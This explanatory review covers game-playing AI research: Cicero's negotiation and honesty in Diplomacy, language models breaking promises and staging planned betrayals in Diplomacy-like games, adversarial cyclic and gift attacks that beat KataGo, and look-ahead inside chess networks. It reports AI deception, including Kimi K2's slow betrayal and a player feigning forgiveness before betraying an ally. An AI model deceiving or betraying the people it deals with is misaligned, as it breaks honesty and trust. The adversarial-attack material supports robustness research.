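A player who keeps a promise may give up a supply centre now in return for help later. That exchange becomes less worthwhile as the game nears its end. In the main experiments with Cicero, games stopped after eight game years, or 16 rounds of negotiation. If nobody had won outright, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their supply centres. A player with ten centres, facing six players with four each, scores 100/196, or 51%. Taking one centre from an ally on the last turn raises this to 121/210, or 58%, and the ally has no turn left to retaliate.

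### How Cicero chooses moves and messages

Cicero, which Meta AI introduced in 2022, was the first program to reach human level at Diplomacy with negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes how it combines a language model, which writes messages, with a planner, which chooses moves. Both learned from games on a Diplomacy website, including 40,408 games with a total of 12.9 million messages. Cicero updates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message:

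1. *Prediction.* A network trained on human games takes in the board, past orders and Cicero's conversations. It gives a probability to each set of orders a player might submit. These probabilities form the *anchor policy*, τ.
2. *Planning.* The planner adjusts the predictions on the assumption that players also pursue their own interests. It then chooses Cicero's orders.
3. *Writing.* The language model receives Cicero's planned orders and a set of orders for the other player, and writes a message that fits both. Among the orders the other player might plausibly accept, Cicero proposes the set that is best for Cicero.
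4. *Filtering.* Several filters check the message before Cicero sends it.

In the planning step, player i looks for the policy π that maximises

U = u(π) − λ · D_KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the player's expected score, D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far π departs from the anchor policy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. DeepNash's training also penalised departures from a reference policy, but Cicero's reference comes from human play.

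If the other players' policies stay fixed, the solution gives each action a a probability proportional to τ(a) · e^(u(a)/λ). Suppose that after a friendly conversation, a human playing England would attack 10% of the time, and that attacking would raise England's expected score by two percentage points:

| λ | Predicted chance that England attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

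Because it is unknown how closely a particular opponent follows human habits, Cicero's planner samples λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, scaled to the uncertainty of the position.

For its own orders, Cicero chooses the action with the highest u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a). If the anchor policy makes keeping a promise 100 times as likely as breaking it, breaking it carries a penalty of 0.003 × ln 100 = 0.014. Cicero would therefore break the promise only if doing so raised its expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points. The seven points available on the last turn of the earlier example exceed that threshold.

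The expected scores come from a value function learned through self-play. The planner simulates only the current turn, then uses this function to estimate each player's final score. The training formula in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) has no discount, so a supply centre a player is likely to take in the final year, 1908, counts in full in 1901. Self-play also steered the program towards human behaviour. An earlier program trained without this was superhuman at a two-player version but did badly in games with several people, because it ignored the conventions that human allies expected.

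Cicero's filters include a group of 16 classifiers, which rejected about half of the language model's messages in league games as likely nonsense. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In sensitive situations, a third compares eight possible messages by their expected effect on the other player's orders and discards the worst three. This helps stop Cicero from warning a neighbour about an attack.

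### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An equal share among the seven players in a game would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The person ahead of it averaged 35% over 11 games, so Cicero was strong but not clearly superhuman.

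Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing a program. In Meta's earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy without messages, some players had tried to identify the program in order to attack it.

Negotiating with other players helped Cicero coordinate. Brown and colleagues compared its final orders with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. Negotiation raised the number of support orders that matched an ally's actual move from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players averaged 3.5.

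### Where could a lasting alliance come from?

Cicero's planner treats each turn as a separate game. Bakhtin and colleagues state that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect relationships over the rest of a game, but they observed it building an alliance by discussing longer-term strategy. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and encouraged Italy to attack Turkey, and Italy asked for help the following year. They don't report how long its alliances usually lasted, but three parts of the program could help sustain one.

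The value function looks furthest ahead. It learned from human-like play, in which neighbours at peace often continue to cooperate, so it may give a high value to a peaceful border. But its inputs are the board and recent orders, not messages. If Cicero attacks England after promising peace, the value function gives the new position the same value as if Cicero had promised nothing, so that value can reflect the harm of making an enemy but not the additional harm of having lied.

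Promises do affect the pull towards human play. Bakhtin and colleagues show this with a position in which Cicero, playing France, has been fighting England and offers to stop. They compare Cicero's plans after three possible replies from England. The board is the same each time, so any differences in the plans must come from the replies.

If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw its fleet. Cicero withdraws its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England says it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack, attacks first with its fleet and keeps its armies at the coast. If England agrees only on the condition that Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because its value function rates leaving both regions as too dangerous.

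People who agree to a truce usually keep it, which makes keeping it a good reply for Cicero, so peace can begin. If the same is true on the next turn, Cicero will cooperate again. An alliance could last for years this way without Cicero ever planning to keep it beyond the current turn.

The third reply also shows how Cicero protects itself from exploitation. Cicero predicts what the other player will do from both their messages and their interests, rather than classifying messages as lies. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) looks for deception by comparing the moves a player proposes with the moves Cicero predicts.

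Memory could also sustain an alliance, because the network behind the anchor policy receives earlier messages and orders. A promise England broke last year can change what Cicero predicts this year. But the input holds only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), including the description of the board. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, so fitting them all in would leave at most seven tokens for each. A promise from 1902 has therefore probably dropped out of the input by 1907. Memory also only helps Cicero react to what England has done, not plan for how England will respond next year if Cicero breaks its word today.

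The pull towards human play is the best-supported of the three explanations, although the truce covers only one turn. Replaying longer games with the old messages removed would show how much memory adds.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they reached human-level performance by controlling Cicero's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues disagree and accuse Cicero of planned deception. In *AI Deception* (2023), they define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and cite Cicero as one of their main examples.

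Cicero's design makes the simplest kind of planned lie unlikely, because the language model receives the orders that Cicero intends to give. This control is imperfect. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, and in a separate test, the filter for contradictory messages caught 65% of them.

Cicero also revises its plan after each message, so it can make a promise that matches its plan and break it minutes later. A human ally would feel just as betrayed as if Cicero had intended to break the promise when making it. The filter that ranks messages by their effect is closer to planned deception, since it can favour a message that hides an attack over one that reveals it. Some definitions of deception include this kind of omission, and others don't.

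Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero's honesty in 24 more games. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. The people knew that some players were programs, but not which ones. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the games. They held 99 of the 168 places, so if all players had been equally good, the copies would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about 1% of the time. The result shows that Cicero was better than these players at games with ten-minute turns. It does not show that Cicero's strategy was superhuman, though Wongkamjan and colleagues see strong evidence of that.

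To find broken promises, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program that extracted promised moves from messages and compared them with the orders that followed:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken promises found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People to other people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

These figures support the description "largely honest", but the method was crude. Experts who checked a sample agreed with only 20 of the 39 cases it had flagged and found eight it had missed. It couldn't recognise a false offer of alliance that mentioned no specific move, and comparing words with orders can't distinguish a planned lie from a change of plan.

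The human players had the opposite impression, suspecting 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. But they were poor at detecting lies. People marked 45 of their own messages to each other as lies, and the recipients spotted only five.

People also lied more to Cicero. They marked 273 of their messages to it as lies, or about 5.3%, compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players believed Cicero didn't hold grudges. If so, they had less reason to keep promises to it, because they expected no punishment later.

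### How much did talking help?

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played only each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. The messages were ordinary conversation, information about moves only, or random messages from old games.

The assigned country mattered much more than the type of message. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.6. The best type of message, information about moves, added only 0.2 compared with random messages, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. This suggests Cicero wins mainly through good tactics.

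But copies of Cicero are a poor substitute for people. Brown and colleagues had already found that sending more messages to other copies hardly changed the result. Cicero's score against six programs that imitated human players fell from 32% to 14% when it sent no messages. Those programs responded to the number of messages almost regardless of their content, so this test probably exaggerates the value of talking.

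In the games with people, Cicero was less persuasive than the human players were. Its suggestions changed a person's planned move 11% of the time, compared with 21% for suggestions from other people.

### Agents that punish broken agreements

Cicero had no explicit rule for punishing a broken promise. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied what happens when agents have such a rule. Their agents agreed on contracts for the next turn instead of using ordinary language. Two agents could agree not to attack each other in one version, while in the other they agreed on the exact orders both would give.

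When every agent kept its contracts, those that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as those that couldn't. But an agent that broke its contracts won two to three times as often as the honest agents. After agreeing to a contract, it simulated the next turn on the assumption that its partner would comply, then chose its own best orders.

Kramár and colleagues then tried two ways of responding. One type of agent refused all further contracts with an agent that had cheated it. A stronger type, the *sanctioning agent*, also chose moves to hurt the cheat for the rest of the game, by maximising

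V_i − αV_j, with α = 1

where V_i is its own estimated chance of winning and V_j is the cheat's. When most of the players were sanctioning agents, those that broke contracts whenever it paid won less often than the rest.

Punishment can be a sacrifice, because a sanctioning agent may accept a lower chance of winning to hurt an agent that broke an agreement. It does this because Kramár and colleagues programmed it to, not because it has worked out that punishing one agent might deter others.

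Kramár and colleagues also designed an agent to exploit the sanctioning agents. It kept every contract until the gain from cheating was above one threshold and its opponents' ability to retaliate was below another. They tested many pairs of thresholds, with more than 40,000 games for each. With the best pair, the agent kept 99.8% of its non-aggression contracts. In the games where it cheated, it waited until turn 82 on average, out of an average of 101. With contracts for exact orders, it kept 99.7% and waited until turn 93 out of 110.

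This agent gives up many small gains to keep its partners' cooperation, then betrays them once they are too weak to respond. Human players use the same strategy, but the agent's designers supplied the rule for it, and training only had to set two numbers. The payoff for waiting was small. The agent won 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents with non-aggression contracts, and 1.0% more often with the other contracts.

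The threat of punishment is not completely stable either. If punishing makes an agent win less often, further training may teach it to stop. Kramár and colleagues suggest that playing several games against the same opponents could give agents more reason to cooperate. In their experiments, no record of an agent's behavior carried over from one game to the next.

### Language models at Diplomacy

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary. The model under test always played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model.

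For four models, they measured how often France broke its promises. The average ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. This doesn't mean that the models were about 50 times as dishonest as Cicero. Cicero's 0.76% is a share of all its messages, while these figures are shares of promises. The method also differed:

1. One copy of GPT-4o looked for promises in France's messages and sorted them into types. Its instructions counted phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as possible promises.
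2. If there were several possible promises, the researchers used the one that GPT-4o was most confident about.
3. A second copy compared the promise with France's next set of orders. Attacking a partner counted as breaking a promise, and so did failing to provide promised help.

The study covered eight games per model. In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o judges at different settings agreed 84% of the time, but Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.5.

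The type of promise made a large difference:

| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 10% broken | 30% broken |
| Don't attack, or protect | 19% | 49% |
| Join an attack | 60% | 62% |
| Support a unit | 66% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that models understand the strategic downsides of their promises. Poor play is a simpler explanation for part of it. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting a unit requires a correct order that matches the partner's move. Across the models they tested, the game rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid.

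Incompetence doesn't explain the difference between Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as easily. Kimi K2 broke far more of its promises to protect or not to attack than Gemini did. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) gives another reason not to treat every broken promise as a lie. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged that more than 98% of 1,864 Diplomacy messages from several models matched the sender's stated objectives. A model can state its objective truthfully and still give orders that don't serve it. Negotiation made OpenAI's o1 play worse, apparently because it couldn't handle the volume of messages.

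Duffy and colleagues' method also misses slow betrayals, since it checks only the next set of orders. In one game, Kimi K2, playing France, told Italy to withdraw two armies and offered peace in return. Italy complied in autumn 1906, and France invaded in spring 1908. In its diary, Kimi K2 explained why the attack was useful, but the quoted entry doesn't show that it had planned the attack when it made the offer. It may have noticed the opportunity only in 1908.

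Kimi K2 was much more trusting in a game against o3. Playing Turkey, it sacrificed Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. On the next turn o3 took Constantinople and moved to capture Ankara, and by autumn 1905 Turkey had lost its last supply centre.

*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes a longer series of betrayals in a different conquest game, which also allows private talks and lying. The player Yellow formed alliances with Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green on turn 6. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue on turn 7 and renewed the alliance on turn 14 to exploit Blue's support, then betrayed Blue on turn 17 and won. Yellow's recorded reasons provide stronger evidence of deliberate deception than its moves alone, but a single game can't show how often such plans succeed.

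## Where strong Go programs misjudge the distant future, 2018 to 2026

Go has no hidden information, and no ally can lie to a player as in Diplomacy, so when a Go program misjudges what will happen later, the error comes from its own estimates or its search. Researchers have closely studied two such errors. Early neural Go programs often could not read ladders, which beginners can read. Superhuman programs have misjudged ring-shaped groups of stones, and amateurs have used this weakness to beat them.

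### Ladders

A player captures a group of stones by filling its last *liberty*, an empty point next to the group. In a *ladder*, the defender's group has one liberty left. The defender extends the group, which gives it two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them. Both sides repeat these moves, and the shape shifts one step diagonally each time. If the ladder reaches the edge of the board, the defender loses every stone in it. If it first runs into another of the defender's stones, a *ladder breaker*, the group escapes, leaving the attacker's stones badly exposed.

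People find ladders easy to read because each step offers almost no choice. But reading one can take about 60 moves, as xela points out in *How LZ reads out ladders*, and one stone on the far side of the board can reverse the result. *Elf OpenGo paper released* quotes a 2019 test of the program ELF OpenGo on 100 ladder positions. Its ladder play generally improved during training, got worse when the researchers lowered the learning rate, and then recovered. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations usually helped, but the program still made mistakes.

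Both the network and the search in a strong Go program have trouble with ladders. The network estimates the result from patterns it learned in self-play, but long ladders are rare in those games because strong players seldom play out a ladder once they know how it ends. One distant stone can also change the result while leaving the board's patterns almost identical. The search adds one new position to its tree with each simulation, so reaching the end of a 60-move ladder takes at least 60 simulations along a single line, and in practice many more. Until then, the search relies on the network's estimates of half-finished ladders, and if those are wrong, it explores other moves instead.

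Developers could have a separate routine read ladders, but a contributor to *Deep learning and ladder blindness* noted that one such fix covered only ladders at or near the current position and missed those that came up deeper in the search. KataGo gives its network the result of such a routine as part of the input. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report that this solved the problem, but that the approach can't fix a weakness nobody knows about.

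### What Leela Zero's network learned about ladders

Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, has no built-in help with ladders. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, tested its network without search on 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether there was a ladder breaker. The network typically gave the attacker's next ladder move a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

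Du then looked for the source of this difference by copying parts of the network's activity from one board to the other. The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Du copied only channel 118 in the first five layers, 1,805 numbers in all, from the board with a breaker. This produced 79.9% of the breaker's effect, measured in log probability, which is enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%.

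Information can travel at most two points across the board per layer, and channel 118 distinguished the two boards almost as soon as the ladder breaker could have influenced it. The network therefore probably doesn't work through the ladder move by move. When Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the channel's activity hardly changed. It seems to mark a stone on the relevant diagonal, and other parts of the network determine whether that stone matters. Du studied ladders in one direction, but two other researchers found similar channels for the other directions.

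This shortcut gives the right answer for common ladders without look-ahead, but it is less reliable for unusual ones. Du used only two starting lengths because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ladders.

### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's replies. A random player would never beat the full-strength program, so the researchers first trained the attacker against early versions of KataGo and moved to later ones as its win rate rose. They then gave KataGo more and more search.

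The first successful attack was a trick with the rules for ending a game. Playing without search, KataGo passed while there were still enemy stones in its territory, and under the computer rules it was using, it got no points for that territory. On average, its estimate at that moment was a win by about 135 points, and the actual result was a loss by 86. Wang and colleagues added a rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost every game. They then trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule in place, and it found a much more serious weakness, the *cyclic attack*:

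1. The attacker places a small group where KataGo is strong. By normal standards, the group is dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, while KataGo mostly plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which decides the game.

In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker started the inner group on move 20 and the outer encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones between them with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

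The attack still worked when KataGo searched:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than any person when it runs 4,096 simulations, and with 10 million it needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from too few games to show whether they differ, but both are clearly below 97.3%.

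The attacker was a weak Go player. It lost to a novice on the research team and reached only a beginner's rank on a public Go server. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the KGS server, which was based on KataGo, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations per move. The attack therefore doesn't depend on an exact move sequence that only a computer could find.

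### Confident until the capture

In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Its value function was wrong about a ring of stones that the attacker had been surrounding for a hundred moves. AlphaGo had overestimated its chances against Lee Sedol for only a few moves.

The shape of the group causes the error. When Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones to break a ring, without changing which groups would survive or what the best move was, KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information would return to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again.

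In a comment on Du's article, Wu suggested that the network makes the same mistake with *eyes*, empty points that a group encloses. A group with two eyes can't be captured, so if the network counts one eye twice, it will rate the ring as completely safe.

The capture is sometimes only a few moves away. Wang and colleagues examined 25 of the attacker's wins against KataGo with ordinary search and 25 against KataGo with 10 million simulations. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in the first set and 8.4 in the second, far fewer than in a long ladder. But even eight moves allow too many lines of play to search them all, and if the network rates the ring as safe, the search devotes few simulations to saving it.

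More search helped in easier cases. Wang and colleagues examined ten decisive positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 simulations. It chose a correct move in five of them with 50,000 simulations and in eight with 500,000. They then gave KataGo a billion simulations in five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

### Three defences

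In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. He reported in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that after two months at the higher share, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many such positions and were still improving. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with search.

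Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network. It won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations and 7 of 40 against KataGo with 100,000. Its win rate against the old network fell from 97% to 56%, which suggests that the two networks had somewhat different weaknesses.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. They trained new attackers against each one:

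| Defended program | New attack | Win rate at 512 simulations | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | – | 59% | 42% |
| The same | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – |
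| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% |

In the *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It then can't capture a stone back, because that would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid.

Wu added positions from both attacks on the December 2023 network to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues needed only another 293 days of computation on a single GPU to train the attacker with the larger ring. Even including the earlier attackers it was built on, its training used 9% as much computation as KataGo's.

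Their second defence repeated this contest nine times. In each round, a copy of KataGo trained partly against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved copy. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker, but the next attacker changed the ring's size or position, or the stones inside it. A person would see these as the same problem with the same solution. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. The training also made KataGo weaker in normal play, where the original network beat the final version in 66% of games.

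For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a *vision transformer*, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. With 32,768 simulations, the transformer played at about the level of the best humans, but it had the same weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 simulations. A much deeper transformer might do better, but convolution alone doesn't explain the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it.

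The KataGo project began releasing larger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not test them, so their results do not show how easily a new attacker could have beaten KataGo in 2025 or 2026.

### No general long view, or rare gaps in one?

These programs may never have had a general ability to judge the distant future. Their networks may have learned many separate patterns, each reliable only in positions like those common in training. In his comment on Du's article, Wu describes Leela Zero's way of counting liberties as "heuristics on top of heuristics". Du's ladder channel fits this description, and so does KataGo's need for new training whenever the ring changes.

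But KataGo also beats the best players in ordinary games, which regularly depend on distant consequences. That supports the view that it generally judges such consequences well, with rare gaps. In *Beyond the Board*, Wu says that self-play covers normal fights between large groups decently, but that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well. A small number of extra training games also stopped each known attack.

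The two explanations predict different effects from more search. If the gaps are narrow, a short search should usually get past them, because the network will correctly judge the positions a few moves later. The gift attack fits this prediction, since Wu calls it a blind spot of only two or three moves, which search fixes more easily than the one involving rings.

If the network has no general method for judging whether a group will survive, it will make the same error in every position leading to the capture. Search then helps only if it reaches the capture, and an attacker can prevent that by setting a longer trap. The strongest cyclic attacks fit this explanation better. The attacker that trained against more search set longer traps, and searching with a billion simulations failed in all five test positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that KataGo needed a larger increase in search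 to overcome the strongest attackers than to overcome a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed.

KataGo's confidence about the future of ring-shaped groups had little basis, and more search did little to make up for that. This weakness doesn't necessarily extend to ordinary positions, where millions of self-play games have tested its estimates. But the rarity of rings in self-play is a poor guide to how often they occur against an opponent who wants one. Wang and colleagues found that the original attacker had still produced a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every lost game they checked.

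## Sacrifice without search: what chess and puzzle networks compute in a single pass, 2019 to 2026

The network in the Go program Leela Zero evaluated common ladders from the positions of the stones, without playing the ladders out. A chess network that sacrifices a knight without any search might do something similar, choosing the move because such sacrifices usually worked in the positions it trained on. Or its layers might work out what happens after the opponent takes the knight, as a search would. The move looks the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine the computation inside the network to tell which process produced it.

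Look-ahead means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one. It matters most in unusual positions, where learned patterns are less reliable. For example, it can show that a familiar sacrifice fails because one pawn stands on a different square.

### How strong is a single pass?

In a *forward pass*, a network processes a position through a fixed number of layers and outputs a result. DeepNash chose almost all its Stratego moves this way. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search if it learned from an engine that does search.

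"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" (2024) trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish 16's estimates of the chance of winning after each legal move. The 15 billion estimates covered positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess, and Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each estimate. To play, the largest model predicts the chance of winning for every legal move and picks the move with the highest.

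The table compares it with other programs. The ratings come from a tournament between them, and the puzzles are 10,000 positions from Lichess. A program solves a puzzle only if it plays the whole solution correctly.

| Program | Search | Elo rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer | none | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's policy network | none | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero's value network | one ply | 1,992 | 82.0% |
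| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy network | none | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela's value network | one ply | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Leela gains 566 rating points from 400 simulations, enough to score about 96% against its policy network alone. Search still adds a lot of strength, but the networks are strong without it. In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level.

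The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that programs play on, that ratings earned against people and against programs may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The network also had some help from search in its games. When its five best moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, Stockfish checked them and chose one. Without this help, the network sometimes failed to finish a won game because it rated a checkmate in three moves the same as one in five and could switch between them. Samuel's checkers program had a similar problem with two kings against one.

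### Sound and unsound sacrifices

Strong chess players who studied the transformer's games found that it often sacrificed material for a long-term advantage. In one game it gave up a pawn on move 21, won a pawn back on move 40 and eventually drew. The network had no record of its earlier moves and evaluated each position afresh, so this delay, though long for a program without search, isn't evidence of a 19-move plan. To stay a pawn down that long, it only had to keep rating the positions without the pawn highly enough.

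Other sacrifices were mistakes. In one game, the network gave up a knight to expose the enemy king. Stockfish judged the sacrifice unsound, and the network won only after the opponent blundered six moves later. In another game, it captured a knight with a rook and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish rated the opponent's as better. On the next move, the network's estimate reversed and matched Stockfish's, so even a short search would probably have exposed the error.

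A smaller version of the transformer also fell in rating from 2,054 to 1,539 when the pieces on the back row started in a random order. This suggests that much of its skill depended on familiar types of position, though not on memorised positions, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for information about future moves inside Leela's policy network. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares in each layer, so the researchers could look for information about a future move on the squares that move involves.

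They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. They removed puzzles that Leela could not solve and puzzles that a much smaller network could, since simple patterns might be enough to solve those. About 22,500 remained. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as Leela's first move in 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. This often happened because the opponent captured a piece that Leela had sacrificed, so the selected puzzles are largely a test of sacrifices.

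In one of these positions, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move, two plies ahead, before it plays the knight move. Jenner and colleagues first tested this with *activation patching*, the method that Du used on Leela Zero's ladder positions. They altered a copy of the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that the much smaller network hardly responded to. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered position, and measured how much this lowered the probability of the winning move.

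In the early layers, the altered square mattered most. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third ply (h4 in the example) mattered most. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because Leela calculates a move's probability from the activations on its starting and landing squares. Patching the third ply's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares lowered them by an average of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

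Information about the third ply also has to reach the part of the network that chooses the first. In a transformer, *attention heads* carry information between positions in the input, here squares. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that set how much information each square receives from every other. One head, L12H12, often carried information from the third ply's landing square to the first's. Setting the single weight for that connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero at once had a much smaller effect.

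Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. When the third ply was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's landing square, except back to the square it came from. Across all the piece types they tested, such blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles that continued beyond the third ply. These heads probably help compute what the piece could do after a future move.

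The third test used a *probe*, a small model trained to read one kind of information from a network's activations. It takes the first move's landing square as given and estimates the probability that the third ply lands on square y, in proportion to

exp(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h₁)

where h_y and h₁ are the activations on square y and on the first move's landing square, and U and V are matrices learned in training. The probe was right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so most of the information must come from what Leela had learned.

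A probe can find information that a network never uses, but in the first two tests, changing the activations and weights also changed the choice of move. Together, the tests are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions, because the selection favoured puzzles that seem to require look-ahead.

### How far ahead does Leela look?

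*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh plies, the player's third and fourth moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth ply affected the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe could detect the seventh ply, but with low accuracy, so it seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. L12H12 was also important for these later moves, which suggests that Leela uses some of the same mechanisms for near and distant moves.

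Among three-ply puzzles, L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square, as in the knight sacrifice on g6. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. Leela may therefore have mechanisms especially suited to short sacrifices, rather than one general procedure for looking ahead.

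Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas a search compares several. Cruz examined 609 puzzles with two promising lines and found evidence that Leela represented both. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made Leela choose the other.

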